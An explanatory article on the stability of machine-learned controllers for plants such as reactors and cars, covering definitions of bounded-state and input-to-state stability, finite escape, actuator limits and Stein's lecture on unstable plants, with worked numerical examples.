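# Bounded-state stability of learned controllers, and what a blow-up means in reactors and autonomous vehicles

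## Feedback loops, states and controllers built by machine learning

A controller is a device or program that steers a physical system by repeatedly taking in measurements and setting something in response. Examples include a thermostat and the software that sets the coolant flow of a chemical reactor or the steering angle of a self-driving car. Engineers have traditionally worked out the controller's rule from equations for the system. Now they often build a learned controller instead, using machine learning. They choose a rule with many adjustable numbers, typically a neural network, and set them using data or trial and error.

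A controller first has to be stable, however it was built. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2008), a widely used textbook, describes stability as "bounded disturbances give bounded errors". The reactor's temperature may drift when the feed changes, and the car may slip sideways in a gust, but these deviations stay within limits. If the system is unstable, the equations predict errors that grow without limit. In practice, the vessel bursts or the car leaves the road before the errors get that far. The exact definitions come later.

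### The parts of a loop

In a heated house, the *plant*, meaning the thing under control, is the house together with its heater. The *state* is the list of numbers that, together with future inputs, determines what the plant will do next. Åström and Murray give the example of the planets, whose motion can be predicted from their present positions and velocities without knowing their past. For the house, the state is the temperature of the air and, because walls store heat, the temperature of the walls. The *action* is whatever the controller sets, here the heater. A *disturbance* is an input the controller does not choose, such as a cold wind, an open window or an error in the thermometer. The *measurement* is what the sensor reports, which may not include the whole state. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature of the air but not of the walls.

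The *controller* is a rule that maps measurements to actions. Researchers in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning described below, call this rule a *policy*. The plant and controller together form the *closed loop*. A heater on a timer runs in open loop because the timer receives no measurement of the room's temperature.

In a closed loop, the controller and the system it controls affect each other, so an engineer cannot judge the controller alone. Åström and Murray warn that feedback can itself create oscillations or runaway. Timing matters even for a thermostat. Heat takes time to arrive, so a good thermostat switches the heater on or off before the room reaches the set temperature.

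Some plants hardly need feedback. *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (El Mabsout, 2022) gives the example of an oven that obeys Newton's law of cooling, so its temperature approaches that of its surroundings at a rate proportional to the difference. A constant heater setting is enough, because the oven settles at the temperature that matches the setting and any deviation dies away without correction. The Wright brothers' aeroplane, by contrast, was unstable, and Åström and Murray recount that the pilot had to correct it continuously. A controller's mistakes matter most in plants of this kind, which engineers call *open-loop unstable* because their state moves away from the operating point when left alone.

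### A plant small enough to check by hand

The simplest open-loop unstable plant has a single number for its state:

x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

Here x(t) is the deviation from the operating point at step t, for instance how many degrees too hot a reactor is. The action is u(t), and w(t) is the disturbance, which is never larger than 1 in size. With no action or disturbance, the deviation grows by 20% a step and doubles about every four steps.

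If the controller applies a correction proportional to the deviation, u = −0.5x, the factor 1.2 becomes 0.7. Each step then removes 30% of the existing deviation but adds a new disturbance. In the worst case, w equals 1 at every step, and a state that starts at zero runs through 1, 1.7, 2.19, 2.53 and so on. These are the partial sums of 1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + …, which never exceed 1/(1 − 0.7), about 3.3, so no sequence of permitted disturbances can push the state past that bound.

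A weaker push, u = −0.1x, also acts in the right direction at every step, but it fails to stabilize the system. The deviation is multiplied by 1.1 at each step, so a deviation of 1 grows to about 13,800 after 100 steps. An observer would notice little wrong at first, since the deviation is only 1.6 after five steps.

| Controller | Factor per step | A deviation of 1 after 100 steps, no disturbance | Limit on the state from a start at zero, worst disturbance |
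|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.2 | about 83 million | none |
| u = −0.1x | 1.1 | about 13,800 | none |
| u = −0.2x | 1.0 | 1 | none: it can gain 1 every step |
| u = −0.5x | 0.7 | practically 0 | about 3.3 |
| u = −1.2x | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| u = −2.5x | −1.3 | about 250 billion | none |

The last row shows how feedback can cause a runaway. The controller overcorrects, so the state changes sign and grows 30% in magnitude at every step, which is worse than having no controller. A controller of the form u = −kx keeps the system stable only if the gain k is strictly between 0.2 and 2.2.

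### Several dimensions

The state x of a real plant is a list of numbers, and a square table of numbers, the matrix A, replaces the 1.2. A *norm* measures the size of the state as a single number, usually the square root of the sum of the squares. If the controller is also linear, u = Kx, and a matrix B describes how actions affect the plant, the closed loop without disturbance is x(t+1) = (A + BK) x(t). Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) use this form to compare the two fields in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*.

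The *eigenvalues* of A + BK now play the role of the factor 0.7 or 1.1. An eigenvalue is a number λ such that the matrix multiplies some nonzero vector by λ. Eigenvalues can be complex numbers, which correspond to oscillation, and their size is then their distance from zero. Without disturbances, a fixed linear loop returns to its operating point from every start if and only if all its eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in size. Harvard University's *Unit 22*, a set of lecture notes on stability, proves this. If a loop meets this condition, its state also stays bounded under bounded disturbances, by the same summing of a shrinking series as above.

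The eigenvalues do not determine how large that bound is. A puzzle in the Harvard notes starts with a thousand dollars in each of two bank accounts. Both lose 0.1% a day, and every day the checking account also receives 1,000 times the balance of the savings account. Both eigenvalues are 0.999, so the loop is stable and all the money eventually disappears, but the checking account first climbs to about 368 million dollars, near day 1,000. A loop can therefore pass the eigenvalue test even though its state grows very large before it decays. The test also requires a fixed matrix, and it can give the wrong answer for a controller that changes as it runs.

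### Four ways to learn a controller

Learning a controller for the small plant can mean finding the single number k, but in a neural network it means finding thousands or millions of numbers. Nobody can read the factor per step from those numbers, so it matters a great deal what the fitting procedure rewards. Four procedures are common.

*Reinforcement learning* works by trial and error. The designer defines a reward for each step, and the learning program tries actions on the plant or, more often, on a simulation of it, then adjusts the policy's parameters to favour actions that led to more reward. The usual objective is the expected sum of all future rewards, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Vernade and colleagues use the example of the Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot rewarded for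 speed rather than for following a prescribed path. The most common form of reinforcement learning is "model-free", meaning that it needs no equations for the plant. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) compares the main families of learned controllers by the guarantees that come with them, and lists "none intrinsic" for model-free reinforcement learning.

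A reward that penalises large deviations does not guarantee that the state stays bounded, as the small plant shows. Let the penalty at each step be 0.1x² + u², which covers both deviation and control effort, and let the discount factor γ be 0.5. Without disturbances, the best controller for this objective is roughly u = −0.144x. Under it, the deviation grows by a factor of 1.056 at each step, so a deviation of 1 reaches about 230 in 100 steps. The total discounted penalty stays finite because the penalty grows by only about 11% per step while its weight halves. Starting from a deviation of 1, the total is 0.27, compared with 0.46 for the stable controller u = −0.5x and 0.36 for no control at all. A learning algorithm that solved this problem perfectly would therefore return an unstable loop. Without the discount, the best controller is stable and multiplies the deviation by about 0.71 at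 each step.

de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025), in *Discounted LQR*, treat the general linear case with quadratic costs of this kind. The optimal controller is sure to make the eigenvalues of the loop smaller than 1 only after multiplication by √γ. With γ at 0.5, that permits eigenvalues up to about 1.41. Their example is stranger than the one above, since the plant has eigenvalues of 0.97 and −0.97 and is stable if left alone. The optimal controller destabilises it for every γ from 0.02 to 0.12. *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in continuous time, where a stabilising solution exists only if the discounting is slow enough. These are heavy discounts. Practitioners commonly set γ near 0.99, and in the linear case stability is certain once γ is close enough to 1, though how close depends on the plant. So the example is no evidence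 that reinforcement learning usually ends this way. It does establish that a controller can be optimal for such an objective and have no bound.

*Imitation* starts from an expert, which may be a human driver or an existing controller that is too slow to run on board. The designer records pairs of states and expert actions, then fits the policy to minimize the average error in its actions over the recorded states. Suppose the expert on the small plant is u = −0.5x, and the recording comes from a calm period in which the state stayed within 0.1 of zero. An imitator that learned u = −0.15x would stay within 0.035 of the expert's action throughout the recording, which looks like a good fit. But its factor is 1.05, so the state would grow by 5% at each step. Schoellig and colleagues list guarantees for imitation, but these come from safety margins or corrections that the designer builds in to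 absorb the error.

*Planning with a learned model* starts with the designer fitting a model that predicts the plant's next state from its present state and action. At every step, the controller uses the model to compare possible sequences of actions over some future period, applies the first action of the sequence with the lowest predicted cost, and plans again from the new measurement. Engineers call this scheme model predictive control. The fitting minimizes prediction error and the planning minimizes predicted cost, and both quantities are calculated using the model. If the fitted model of the small plant had a coefficient of 1.0 instead of the true 1.2, and the planner chose u = −0.1x, the deviation would shrink by 10% per step in the model but grow by 10% per step in the plant.

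Minimizing prediction error does not guarantee that even the learned model itself is stable. *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues, 2025) describes a popular kind of learned model, the deep Koopman operator, in which a neural network translates measurements into new coordinates and a matrix advances those coordinates by one step. Training reduces prediction and reconstruction errors but does not force the matrix's eigenvalues to stay below 1 in magnitude. Drgoňa and colleagues ensure this by writing the matrix in a form that keeps its stretching factors within chosen limits. The resulting model is stable, which is useful when the real process is also known to be stable. The constraint would be wrong for a model of an open-loop unstable plant without its controller.

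*Adjustment during operation* has been part of control engineering since the 1960s, under the name of adaptive control. Vernade and colleagues mention early versions for high-performance aircraft and industrial plants. In one standard design, a reference model describes how the plant should respond, and an update rule changes the controller's numbers to reduce the gap between that response and the measured one. This running error is the objective. A crude rule for the small plant would start with no control and raise the gain k by 0.1x² at each step, so that control gets stronger as long as a deviation persists. From a deviation of 1, this works well without disturbances. The state peaks at 1.32, the gain settles near 0.73 and the deviation dies out. From a deviation of 10, the gain jumps to 10, far above the permitted 2.2, and the state goes to 12, then −106, then about 2,450.

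Adaptive control is also the field where researchers have worked hardest to add the guarantee of stability that the objective alone lacks. According to Vernade and colleagues, much of the field's literature over the past three decades is about constructing Lyapunov functions, energy-like quantities whose decrease proves that a loop is stable. Designers can also add to the other three procedures, by writing limits on the state into the planning problem or restricting which policies the training may return.

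In *A Paradigm Transition Bridging Control Theory and Machine Learning*, Quan (2026) proposes stabilization learning, which makes stability the primary goal and optimality secondary, the reverse of the usual order in reinforcement learning. The policy has to bring the state's distance from a desired set down to zero and, in the version with constraints, keep the state out of a forbidden region at all times. Training can then target these requirements directly, but showing that a particular trained network meets them still takes a proof or a test of the closed loop.

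## Definitions of a bounded state

Under the controller u = −0.5x, the small plant is bounded in every sense control engineers use. Many loops are bounded in only some of these senses. Some stay put when undisturbed but drift away under a constant push, while others never come to rest but never go far. Engineers have separate definitions for these cases, so a claim that a learned controller "keeps the state bounded" means little unless the reader knows which definition applies.

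### One bound for all disturbances

The definition closest to the everyday idea is *bounded-input bounded-state stability*. Ng and Kim, in *Stable adaptive control with online learning*, state it for a loop that starts at zero:

for every c₁ > 0 there is a c₂ > 0 such that, for all disturbance sequences with ‖w(t)‖ ≤ c₁ at every t, ‖x(t)‖ ≤ c₂ at every t.

For any limit c₁ on the size of the disturbances, there is a level c₂ that the state never exceeds under any disturbances within that limit. For the small plant with factor 0.7, c₂ is c₁/0.3, or about 3.3 times c₁.

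The order of the phrases matters. Because c₂ comes after c₁, it may depend on the size of the disturbances, as it must if harder pushes move the plant further. But c₂ comes before the disturbance sequence and the time, so the same c₂ must hold for every sequence and every time. If c₂ could depend on t, the definition would exclude almost nothing. For example, under u = −0.1x and a constant push of 1, the small plant reaches about 138,000 after 100 steps, but its state is finite at every step, so it would still count as bounded.

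Choosing c₂ after the disturbance sequence is a subtler mistake. Suppose a rule sets x(1) = 1/w(0), or 0 if w(0) is 0, and then holds the state there. Every run is bounded, but w(0) = 0.001 gives a state of 1,000 and w(0) = 0.000001 gives a million, so no single number bounds all the runs. Ng and Kim let an adversary pick any disturbances within the limit, rather than assigning them probabilities, so the same bound must hold for every sequence the adversary could pick.

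Ceragioli (1998), in *External Stabilization of Discontinuos Systems and Nonsmooth Control Lyapunov-like Functions*, gives a version that also covers the starting state. For each R there must be an S such that, if the starting state and the input are both smaller than R, the state stays smaller than S at all later times. She calls the property *uniform* because the same S must work whenever the run begins. This matters for a loop that changes with time, for instance because its controller keeps learning. Ng and Kim's definition loses little generality by starting at zero, because their disturbance acts on every component of the state, so the first disturbance can put the state anywhere within c₁ of zero.

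A fixed linear controller has this property if and only if it passes the eigenvalue test, as Ng and Kim note. The bound on the state, c₂, can still be enormous for a loop that passes. In the Harvard puzzle of the two bank accounts, for example, if someone pays one extra dollar a day into savings, savings settle at 1,000 dollars. The checking account then receives a million dollars a day and levels off at a billion.

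### Bounded outputs and hidden states

Engineers often care about, or can only measure, some quantity y that depends on the state. *Bounded-input bounded-output stability* is the same definition with y in place of x: for every c₁ there is a c₂ such that disturbances within c₁ keep ‖y(t)‖ within c₂ at all times. If y is a continuous function of the state, a bounded state gives a bounded output. The reverse can fail badly. Write x′ for the rate at which x changes, and take

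x₁′ = −x₁ + w,  x₂′ = x₂,  y = x₁.

The output y never exceeds its starting size or the largest disturbance, whichever is greater, but x₂, which no sensor measures, grows by a factor of about 2.7 per unit of time. If x₂ starts at one millionth, it reaches 1 just before time 14 and 1,000 just before time 21, while a monitor on y shows nothing unusual. The disturbance never enters the second equation, so x₂ would stay at zero if it started at exactly zero. The loop would therefore pass a test that always began from rest, even if the test recorded both variables. Ceragioli's definition reveals the fault because it covers every start within R.

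*Detectability* rules out such hidden growth. Sontag's *Input to State Stability and Related Notions* uses a version in which the state must tend to zero whenever the output stays at zero. In a linear loop, detectability ensures that a bounded output implies a bounded state, because an engineer can build a stable linear estimator that computes the state from the inputs and outputs. If those signals are bounded, so is the estimate, and since its error tends to zero, the true state is bounded too.

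A definition's name does not reliably show whether it bounds the state or the output, so it is safer to check which symbol is inside the norm. Ng and Kim call their definition "bounded-input bounded-output" although it bounds the state, which is harmless in their setting because they treat the whole state as the output. Ceragioli describes her theorem on bounded states as a different version of one that Varaiya and Liu published in 1966 under a title about bounded outputs.

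### A loop left alone

Older definitions leave out disturbances altogether and ask how the state moves from a given start. Bacciotti (2001), in *Stability Analysis based on direct Liapunov Method*, a set of lecture notes, gives the standard ones:

- *Lagrange stability*: for each R there is an S such that ‖x(0)‖ < R implies ‖x(t)‖ < S for all t ≥ 0.
- *Lyapunov stability* of a rest point at zero: for each ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that ‖x(0)‖ < δ implies ‖x(t)‖ < ε for all t ≥ 0.
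- *Asymptotic stability*: the rest point is Lyapunov stable and, in addition, the state tends to zero from every start within some distance of it. If this holds from every start whatever, the stability is *global*.

Lagrange stability means that trajectories stay bounded. For any bounded range of starting states, however large, there is a bound S, possibly larger still, that trajectories from that range never exceed. Lyapunov stability concerns staying near a particular point. Given any tolerance ε, however small, it guarantees only that trajectories starting close enough to the point stay within ε of it.

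For linear loops the two properties are equivalent, and Bacciotti leaves the proof as an exercise. Doubling the initial state of a linear loop doubles its whole trajectory. So if trajectories that start within δ of the origin stay within ε of it, those that start within R stay within Rε/δ. The same scaling argument proves the converse.

In nonlinear loops, stability of a rest point and boundedness of trajectories do not imply each other. The van der Pol oscillator, originally a model of an electrical circuit, obeys x″ = μ(1 − x²)x′ − x, where x″ is the rate of change of x′ and μ is a positive constant. The term containing μ adds energy while x is between −1 and 1, so any small deviation from rest grows, and outside that range it removes energy. The motion settles into a permanent oscillation with an amplitude of about 2, so every trajectory is bounded even though the rest point is unstable.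 For x′ = −x + x³, the rest point at zero is asymptotically stable because the state returns to it from any start between −1 and 1, but a solution starting at 2 becomes infinite after 0.14 units of time.

Bacciotti's definition of asymptotic stability requires that trajectories starting near the rest point stay near it and that they converge to it. The first condition is needed because in some nonlinear systems every trajectory eventually returns to the rest point, but some make a large excursion first, however close to it they start. In a linear loop, convergence alone is sufficient.

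The definitions so far leave out disturbances, which can make the state of a stable loop grow without bound. Under u = −0.2x, the small plant becomes x(t+1) = x(t) + w(t), where w is the disturbance. When w is zero, the state stays constant, so the loop is stable in both Lagrange's and Lyapunov's sense. A constant disturbance of 0.01 takes the state from zero to 1 after 100 steps and to 1,000 after 100,000. The level in a tank rises this way when slightly more flows in than out. Ceragioli points out that a loop with the bounded-input bounded-state property is also Lagrange stable, since zero is a permitted input, but that the converse is false in general.

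### From returning to rest to resisting disturbances

The sum fails because it has no tendency to return to rest. Dashkovskiy (2025) states in *Introduction to input-to-state stability* that a linear loop that returns to rest from every start also stays bounded under bounded disturbances, but a nonlinear loop that does so will not necessarily stay bounded.

Sontag's example of the failure is x′ = −arctan x + w. The restoring term always points towards zero, so without a disturbance the state returns to zero from any starting point. But arctan x never exceeds π/2, about 1.57, so under a constant disturbance of 2 the state grows by at least 0.43 in every unit of time. Disturbances smaller than π/2 leave the state bounded, but the bound grows rapidly with their size. From a start at zero, disturbances of size up to 1 keep the state within 1.6, those up to 1.5 within about 14, and those up to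 1.57 within about 1,260. A simulation with disturbances of size 1 would look excellent, but the loop fails the definition, which requires a bound at *every* c₁, because it has none when c₁ is 1.58 or more.

Sontag also gives a more physical example, a robot arm that rotates about a pivot while its hand slides in and out. The controller pulls the angle and the length towards their target values, as springs and dampers would. When the targets are fixed, the arm settles on them. But some target movements, even within fixed limits, produce what Sontag calls "nonlinear resonance", and the state grows without bound. A control loop can therefore pass every test with a fixed target and still lack the bounded-state property.

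The definition that closes this gap is *input-to-state stability*, which Sontag introduced. A loop has it if

‖x(t)‖ ≤ β(‖x(0)‖, t) + γ(largest ‖w‖ so far)

for every start, every disturbance and every time. The function β grows with the size of the start and fades to zero as time passes. The function γ is zero for zero disturbance and grows with its size. For the small plant with factor 0.7, the inequality reads |x(t)| ≤ 0.7ᵗ|x(0)| + 3.3 × (largest |w|). Sontag arrives at the general form by taking the linear estimate and allowing curved changes of variables in both state and input, on the principle that a notion of stability should not depend on the coordinates in which an engineer happens to write the system.

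Input-to-state stability implies the bounded-state property, because β is largest at the start and γ does not depend on time. It also implies global asymptotic stability when the disturbance is zero. Conversely, Sontag and Wang proved that a system is input-to-state stable if its undisturbed rest point is stable and if, in the long run, the state stays within a bound that depends only on the size of the disturbance. A chain of input-to-state stable systems, each driving the next, is also input-to-state stable, so an engineer can check the parts separately.

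Boundedness under bounded disturbances does not give input-to-state stability, even together with global asymptotic stability. Imagine that the disturbance can jam the controller:

x(t+1) = (0.7 + 0.3 min(|w(t)|, 1)) x(t).

The deviation shrinks by 30% per step when the disturbance w is 0, but if w is held at 1, it stays at its starting value. A reactor that starts 50 degrees too hot would then remain 50 degrees too hot. The state is still bounded, because it never exceeds its starting value.

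*Uniform ultimate boundedness* excludes this behaviour. It requires that, for a given limit on the disturbances, there is a level b such that for every R there is a time T after which every state that started within R stays within b. Only T may depend on R. For the small plant with factor 0.7 and disturbances up to 1, b = 4 is enough, and T is 14 steps for starting deviations up to 100 and 27 steps for those up to 10,000. The definition does not limit how large the state can become before T. If the rule that updates the state at each step is continuous, however, the states reached from a bounded set of starts within a fixed number of steps are also bounded, so an ultimate bound for every size of disturbance implies the bounded-state property.

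Pontes Duff, Goyal and Benner (2024), in *Stability-Certified Learning of Control Systems with Quadratic Nonlinearities*, derive both kinds of bound for models fitted to data. (These are models of plants, and the inputs are whatever acts on the plant.) Their model has a linear part that drains energy, a quadratic part that moves energy between components without adding any, and an input matrix B. If σ is the slowest rate at which the linear part drains energy, the input can outweigh the drain only while the state is smaller than

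r = ‖B‖ × (largest ‖u‖) / σ.

The state therefore never exceeds the larger of its starting size and r, and its excess over r shrinks at least as fast as e^(−σt). Bounds this explicit are rare for nonlinear loops. For example, if σ = 0.5, ‖B‖ = 1 and inputs are at most 2, then r is 4, and a state that starts at 100 falls below 5 within about 9 units of time.

An ultimate bound is still weaker than input-to-state stability, because it may stay well above zero when the disturbance is zero. The equation x′ = x − x³ + w is an example. Its rest point at zero is unstable, and without a disturbance the state settles at 1 or −1 from any nonzero start. If the disturbance w never exceeds 6 in magnitude, a state that starts between −2 and 2 stays there, because x³ − x exceeds 6 for every x above 2 and is less than −6 for every x below −2.

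| Loop | Bounded when undisturbed (Lagrange) | Rest point at zero Lyapunov stable | Undisturbed state returns to zero from every start | Bounded under bounded disturbances | Input-to-state stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x(t+1) = 0.7x(t) + w(t) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| the sum, x(t+1) = x(t) + w(t) | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| x′ = x − x³ + w | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| x′ = −arctan x + w | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
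| the jammed controller | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| the hidden mode | no | no | no | no | no |

For a fixed linear loop whose disturbance reaches every component of the state, the last three columns always agree.

A disturbance can be measured by its accumulated size over time instead of its peak. Sontag describes a weaker property, *integral* input-to-state stability, in which the bound on the state depends on this total. The arctan loop has this property, since its state can never exceed its starting value plus the accumulated size of the pushes. This keeps the state bounded after a few short shocks, but does not guarantee a bounded state in a steady crosswind, because the total grows without limit.

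### A position that is meant to grow

A car at 30 metres per second is 108 kilometres from its starting point after an hour. If the state includes the car's position, no definition above can hold, and bounding the position would be undesirable anyway. The distance from the intended path should stay bounded instead.

Control theory handles this by choosing the output, y. Sontag lists tracking errors and the distance to a target set, such as a periodic orbit, as possible outputs. *Lyapunov Characterizations of Input to Output Stability* (Sontag and Wang, 1999) studies input-to-output stability, in which the controller regulates an output but not necessarily the whole state. The inequality is the one for input-to-state stability, with y(t) on the left in place of the state. For example, the van der Pol oscillator's distance to its permanent oscillation tends to zero unless it starts at its rest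 point, so someone who wants that oscillation would call the system stable.

This freedom brings back the problem of the hidden mode, because any quantity the output omits may grow. In a car, growth is harmless for the odometer reading but dangerous for sideways slip. The reference must be chosen with the same care, because if the software replans the path from the car's current position at every step, the error from the path is always small, wherever the car goes.

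### Random disturbances

The definitions so far assume that each disturbance has a maximum size. Engineers often model noise with a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), in which very large values are rare but possible, so no c₁ bounds the disturbance. The usual replacement is *mean-square boundedness*, which means that there is a number M such that the average of ‖x(t)‖² over all possible runs is at most M at every time t. Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2025) claim this property in *Thompson Sampling-Based Learning and Control for Unknown Dynamic Systems* for a controller that improves itself during operation by trying out candidate control laws.

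Suppose the small plant multiplies its state by 0.7 at each step and adds independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The variance v of the state settles where v = 0.7²v + 1, at about 1.96, so the standard deviation is 1.4. A level of 7 is five standard deviations from the mean, and the probability that the state is above 7 or below −7 at any given step is about 6 in 10 million. A controller that runs ten steps a second takes about 316 million steps a year, so on average the state is outside the level on about 180 of them. These are mostly separate events, since only about 3 in 100 are directly followed by another.

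Raising the level L makes crossings rarer but doesn't rule them out. A single noise value above 1.7L carries the state past L from anywhere within ±L. Such a value has the same positive probability at every step, so one eventually occurs and no fixed bound holds forever. A useful bound therefore has to come with a probability and a period. Starting from rest, the chance of leaving a band of ±7.8 within an hour is below 1 in 1,000. To keep the chance that low over a year, the band has to be ±9.8.

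These figures assume that the bell curve holds far out in its tails, where engineers seldom have data to check it. Without further assumptions about the noise, a theorem that a learned controller keeps the state mean-square bounded guarantees much less. By Chebyshev's inequality, a state with a mean square of 1.96 is beyond 7 with a probability of at most 1.96/49, or 4 in 100. That would allow over 12 million steps a year beyond 7, instead of 180.

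An average can also mislead in the opposite direction. If the state is multiplied at each step by either 0.3 or 1.6, with equal probability, it shrinks by about 31% a step in a typical run and decays to zero in almost every run. The mean square nevertheless grows by 32.5% a step without limit, because it is dominated by a few runs that draw 1.6 unusually often. Whether such a loop counts as stable depends on whether the operator is responsible for one plant or ten thousand.

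### What a boundedness claim has to specify

Engineers sometimes write that a state is "bounded in a suitable sense". As the cases above show, this can leave open which variables are bounded, relative to what, against which disturbances, for how long and with what certainty. They also need to specify the norm. For a state with finitely many components, a bound in one norm implies a bound in any other, but the sizes can differ greatly. Suppose a model divides a reactor into 10,000 cells and its norm is the root-mean-square temperature error over all of them. If one cell is 500 degrees too hot and the rest have no error, the norm is 5 degrees. The maximum error over the cells would be 500 degrees, which is the relevant figure for a hot spot.

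A complete claim for the small plant under u = −0.5x could look like this:

| What to specify | For the small plant |
|---|---|
| Variables | the temperature x, which is the whole state |
| Relative to what | the operating point, with a start at x(0) = 0 |
| Norm | absolute value in degrees, at every step |
| Disturbances | independent Gaussian noise, standard deviation 1 |
| Limit | 9.8 degrees |
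| For how long | one year at ten steps a second |
| How surely | with a probability of at least 99.9% |

If the noise could never exceed 5, the last two entries would become "for ever" and "with certainty", but the limit would have to rise to 16.7 degrees.

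## What a blow-up is, and when a bounded state is a safe one

Engineers say that a state blows up when it has no bound, and they use the phrase for three different events. In a model, the state may grow exponentially, eventually passing every level while staying finite at every moment. It may instead become infinite at a definite time, which mathematicians call *finite escape*. In a plant, a quantity crosses a physical limit, as when the pressure in a vessel exceeds what the walls can hold. The damage always happens at such a limit, because no real temperature or yaw rate (how fast a car turns about its vertical axis) becomes infinite.

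### Exponential growth, finite escape and physical limits

Starting from 1, the solution of x′ = x grows exponentially, doubling every 0.69 units of time. According to NYU's course notes *Blow-up* (2026), solutions of linear equations are finite at every time, however fast they grow.

Solutions of x′ = x², by contrast, can become infinite in finite time. The rate of change of 1/x is −x′/x², which equals −1, so if x starts at 1, 1/x falls to 0 at t = 1. The solution is therefore x = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. Going from 1 to 2 takes half a unit of time, from 2 to 4 a quarter and from 4 to 8 an eighth, so infinitely many doublings fit into one unit. Peet shows in lecture notes on control that x becomes infinite at time 1/x₀ for any positive start x₀. From a negative start, x stays finite and rises towards zero.

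Simple models of chemical reactions can have the same property. *Finite escape time*, from Mathematics of Reaction Networks, gives an example. In such a model, a substance can multiply without using anything up, which cannot happen in a real vessel.

The two kinds of growth are more closely related than they look. Orsi, Praly and Mareels (1998) use the fact that dividing the right-hand side of an equation by a positive function changes only the speed at which the state moves along its path. For positive x, dividing x² by x gives x′ = x. Both equations therefore take the state through the same values, but on different clocks, and the difference lies in how much time is left to act:

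| Level | Time to reach it from 1 under x′ = x | Time to reach it from 1 under x′ = x² |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.61 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.999 |

Suppose a vessel fails at 10 and an alarm sounds at 5. The operator has 0.69 units of time to respond under exponential growth (x′ = x), but only 0.10 under x′ = x². A vessel ten times as strong would give the operator 2.3 more units in the first case and 0.09 more in the second.

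Finite escape can also mislead someone who tests a controller in simulation. A simple simulation of x′ = x² with time steps of 0.1 adds 0.1x² to the state at each step and reaches about 6.1 at t = 1, when the exact solution is infinite. The tester would conclude that the vessel had survived, although the exact solution passed 10 at t = 0.9.

NYU's notes also explain that an equation whose solution becomes infinite stops describing the physical system accurately some time before the escape. A diverging model is therefore evidence that the plant will leave the range of states in which the model holds. Beyond that range, the growth may level off because something runs out, or a new effect may speed it up. A vessel whose limit lies within the range will burst before either can happen.

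### Why limited actuators make stability local

A coolant valve has a maximum opening, and an aircraft control surface has a maximum angle and turning rate. The linear loops considered so far have no such limits, so a deviation ten times as large always gets a correction ten times as large.

Suppose an unstable plant follows x′ = px + u, where p is positive and the action u cannot exceed U in size. If x is above U/p, it keeps rising even when the controller pushes down with full force, because px is larger than U. The excess over U/p grows at least as fast as e^(pt). With p = 0.5 and U = 2, no controller can bring back a state above 4. The *region of attraction*, the set of starting states from which the loop returns to its operating point, must lie between −4 and 4.

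In *Saturated feedback stabilizability to trajectories for the Schlögl parabolic equation*, Azmi, Kunisch and Rodrigues (2021) prove that a controller with unlimited action can stabilise any plant of this form from every start, but that no controller with limited action can do so if the plant is unstable. Their main result is that a sufficiently large but limited action does work from every start in a nonlinear model of a chemical reaction. That model has an unstable rest point, but a cubic term pulls very large deviations back without control. Limited actuators therefore restrict stability to a region when the plant keeps diverging at large deviations, as every unstable linear plant does.

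In the small plant, x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + w(t), an action of at most 2 can cancel the 20% growth only while the deviation is below 10. If a disturbance of 1 pushes outwards at every step, only half of the action is left to oppose the growth, and this threshold drops to 5. Under u = −0.5x, a state that starts at zero never exceeds about 3.3, where the action is only about 1.7. The actuator therefore never reaches its limit, and an engineer watching the loop in normal operation could not tell that the action was limited.

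### Stein's three claims

In *Respect the Unstable*, a lecture to control engineers, Stein (1989) made three claims about plants that are unstable without a controller. They are harder to control than stable ones, by an amount engineers can calculate. They cannot run safely without their controllers. The closed loop is only locally stable, for the reason just given. The printed version, Stein (2003), adds notes on what happened to his examples.

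Stein illustrated the difficulty with a stick balanced upright on the hand. A long stick is easy to balance, a shorter one is harder, and a very short one is impossible. If all the mass is at the top, a small tilt grows with time t like e^(pt), where p = √(g/L), g is gravitational acceleration and L is the stick's length. The growth rate p, which engineers call the *unstable pole*, is about 3 per second for a one-metre stick and 10 per second for a ten-centimetre one.

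What matters is how p compares with the *available bandwidth*, the highest frequency up to which the real hardware responds as the designer expects. Stein put it at 10 to 15 radians per second for a person, or about two cycles per second. The link between the two numbers is a theorem of Hendrik Bode about *sensitivity*, the factor by which feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance at each frequency. A factor below 1 means that feedback helps, and a factor above 1 means that it makes things worse. For a plant with one unstable pole p and a stable controller, the logarithm of the sensitivity, added up over all frequencies, equals πp:

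∫ ln|s(ω)| dω = πp.

For a stable plant with a stable controller, the total is zero, so any improvement at one frequency causes a deterioration at another. Stein compared the designer to someone digging a ditch, who can move the dirt but can't get rid of it. An unstable plant adds further deterioration that no design method can remove.

The hardware is predictable only up to the available bandwidth Ω, so nearly all of this total has to fit below Ω. Even if the designer spreads it evenly, the sensitivity is about e^(πp/Ω). For a person, Ω is 12.5, which gives a sensitivity of 2.2 for a one-metre stick, 4.2 for a 30-centimetre stick and 12 for a 10-centimetre stick. At such high values, a small imperfection in the person's response is enough to make the loop unstable.

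The X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings, had an unstable pole of 6 radians per second in some flight conditions, so a deviation doubled about every 0.12 seconds. According to Stein, flying it by hand would have been like balancing a one-foot stick. The bending of the fuselage and the sampling rate of the computers limited the bandwidth to about 40 radians per second. This was less than seven times the unstable pole, and Stein's rule of thumb is at least ten times. Given the performance the designers wanted at low frequencies, Bode's theorem implied a sensitivity of at least 1.75 over some range of frequencies. The largest achievable phase margin, which measures how much extra lag a loop can have before it becomes unstable, was about 35 degrees, whereas the military standard required 45. Several teams used advanced design software to look for an acceptable controller and recognised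 only late in the work that none existed. The aircraft flew under an exemption and completed 374 test flights without an accident.

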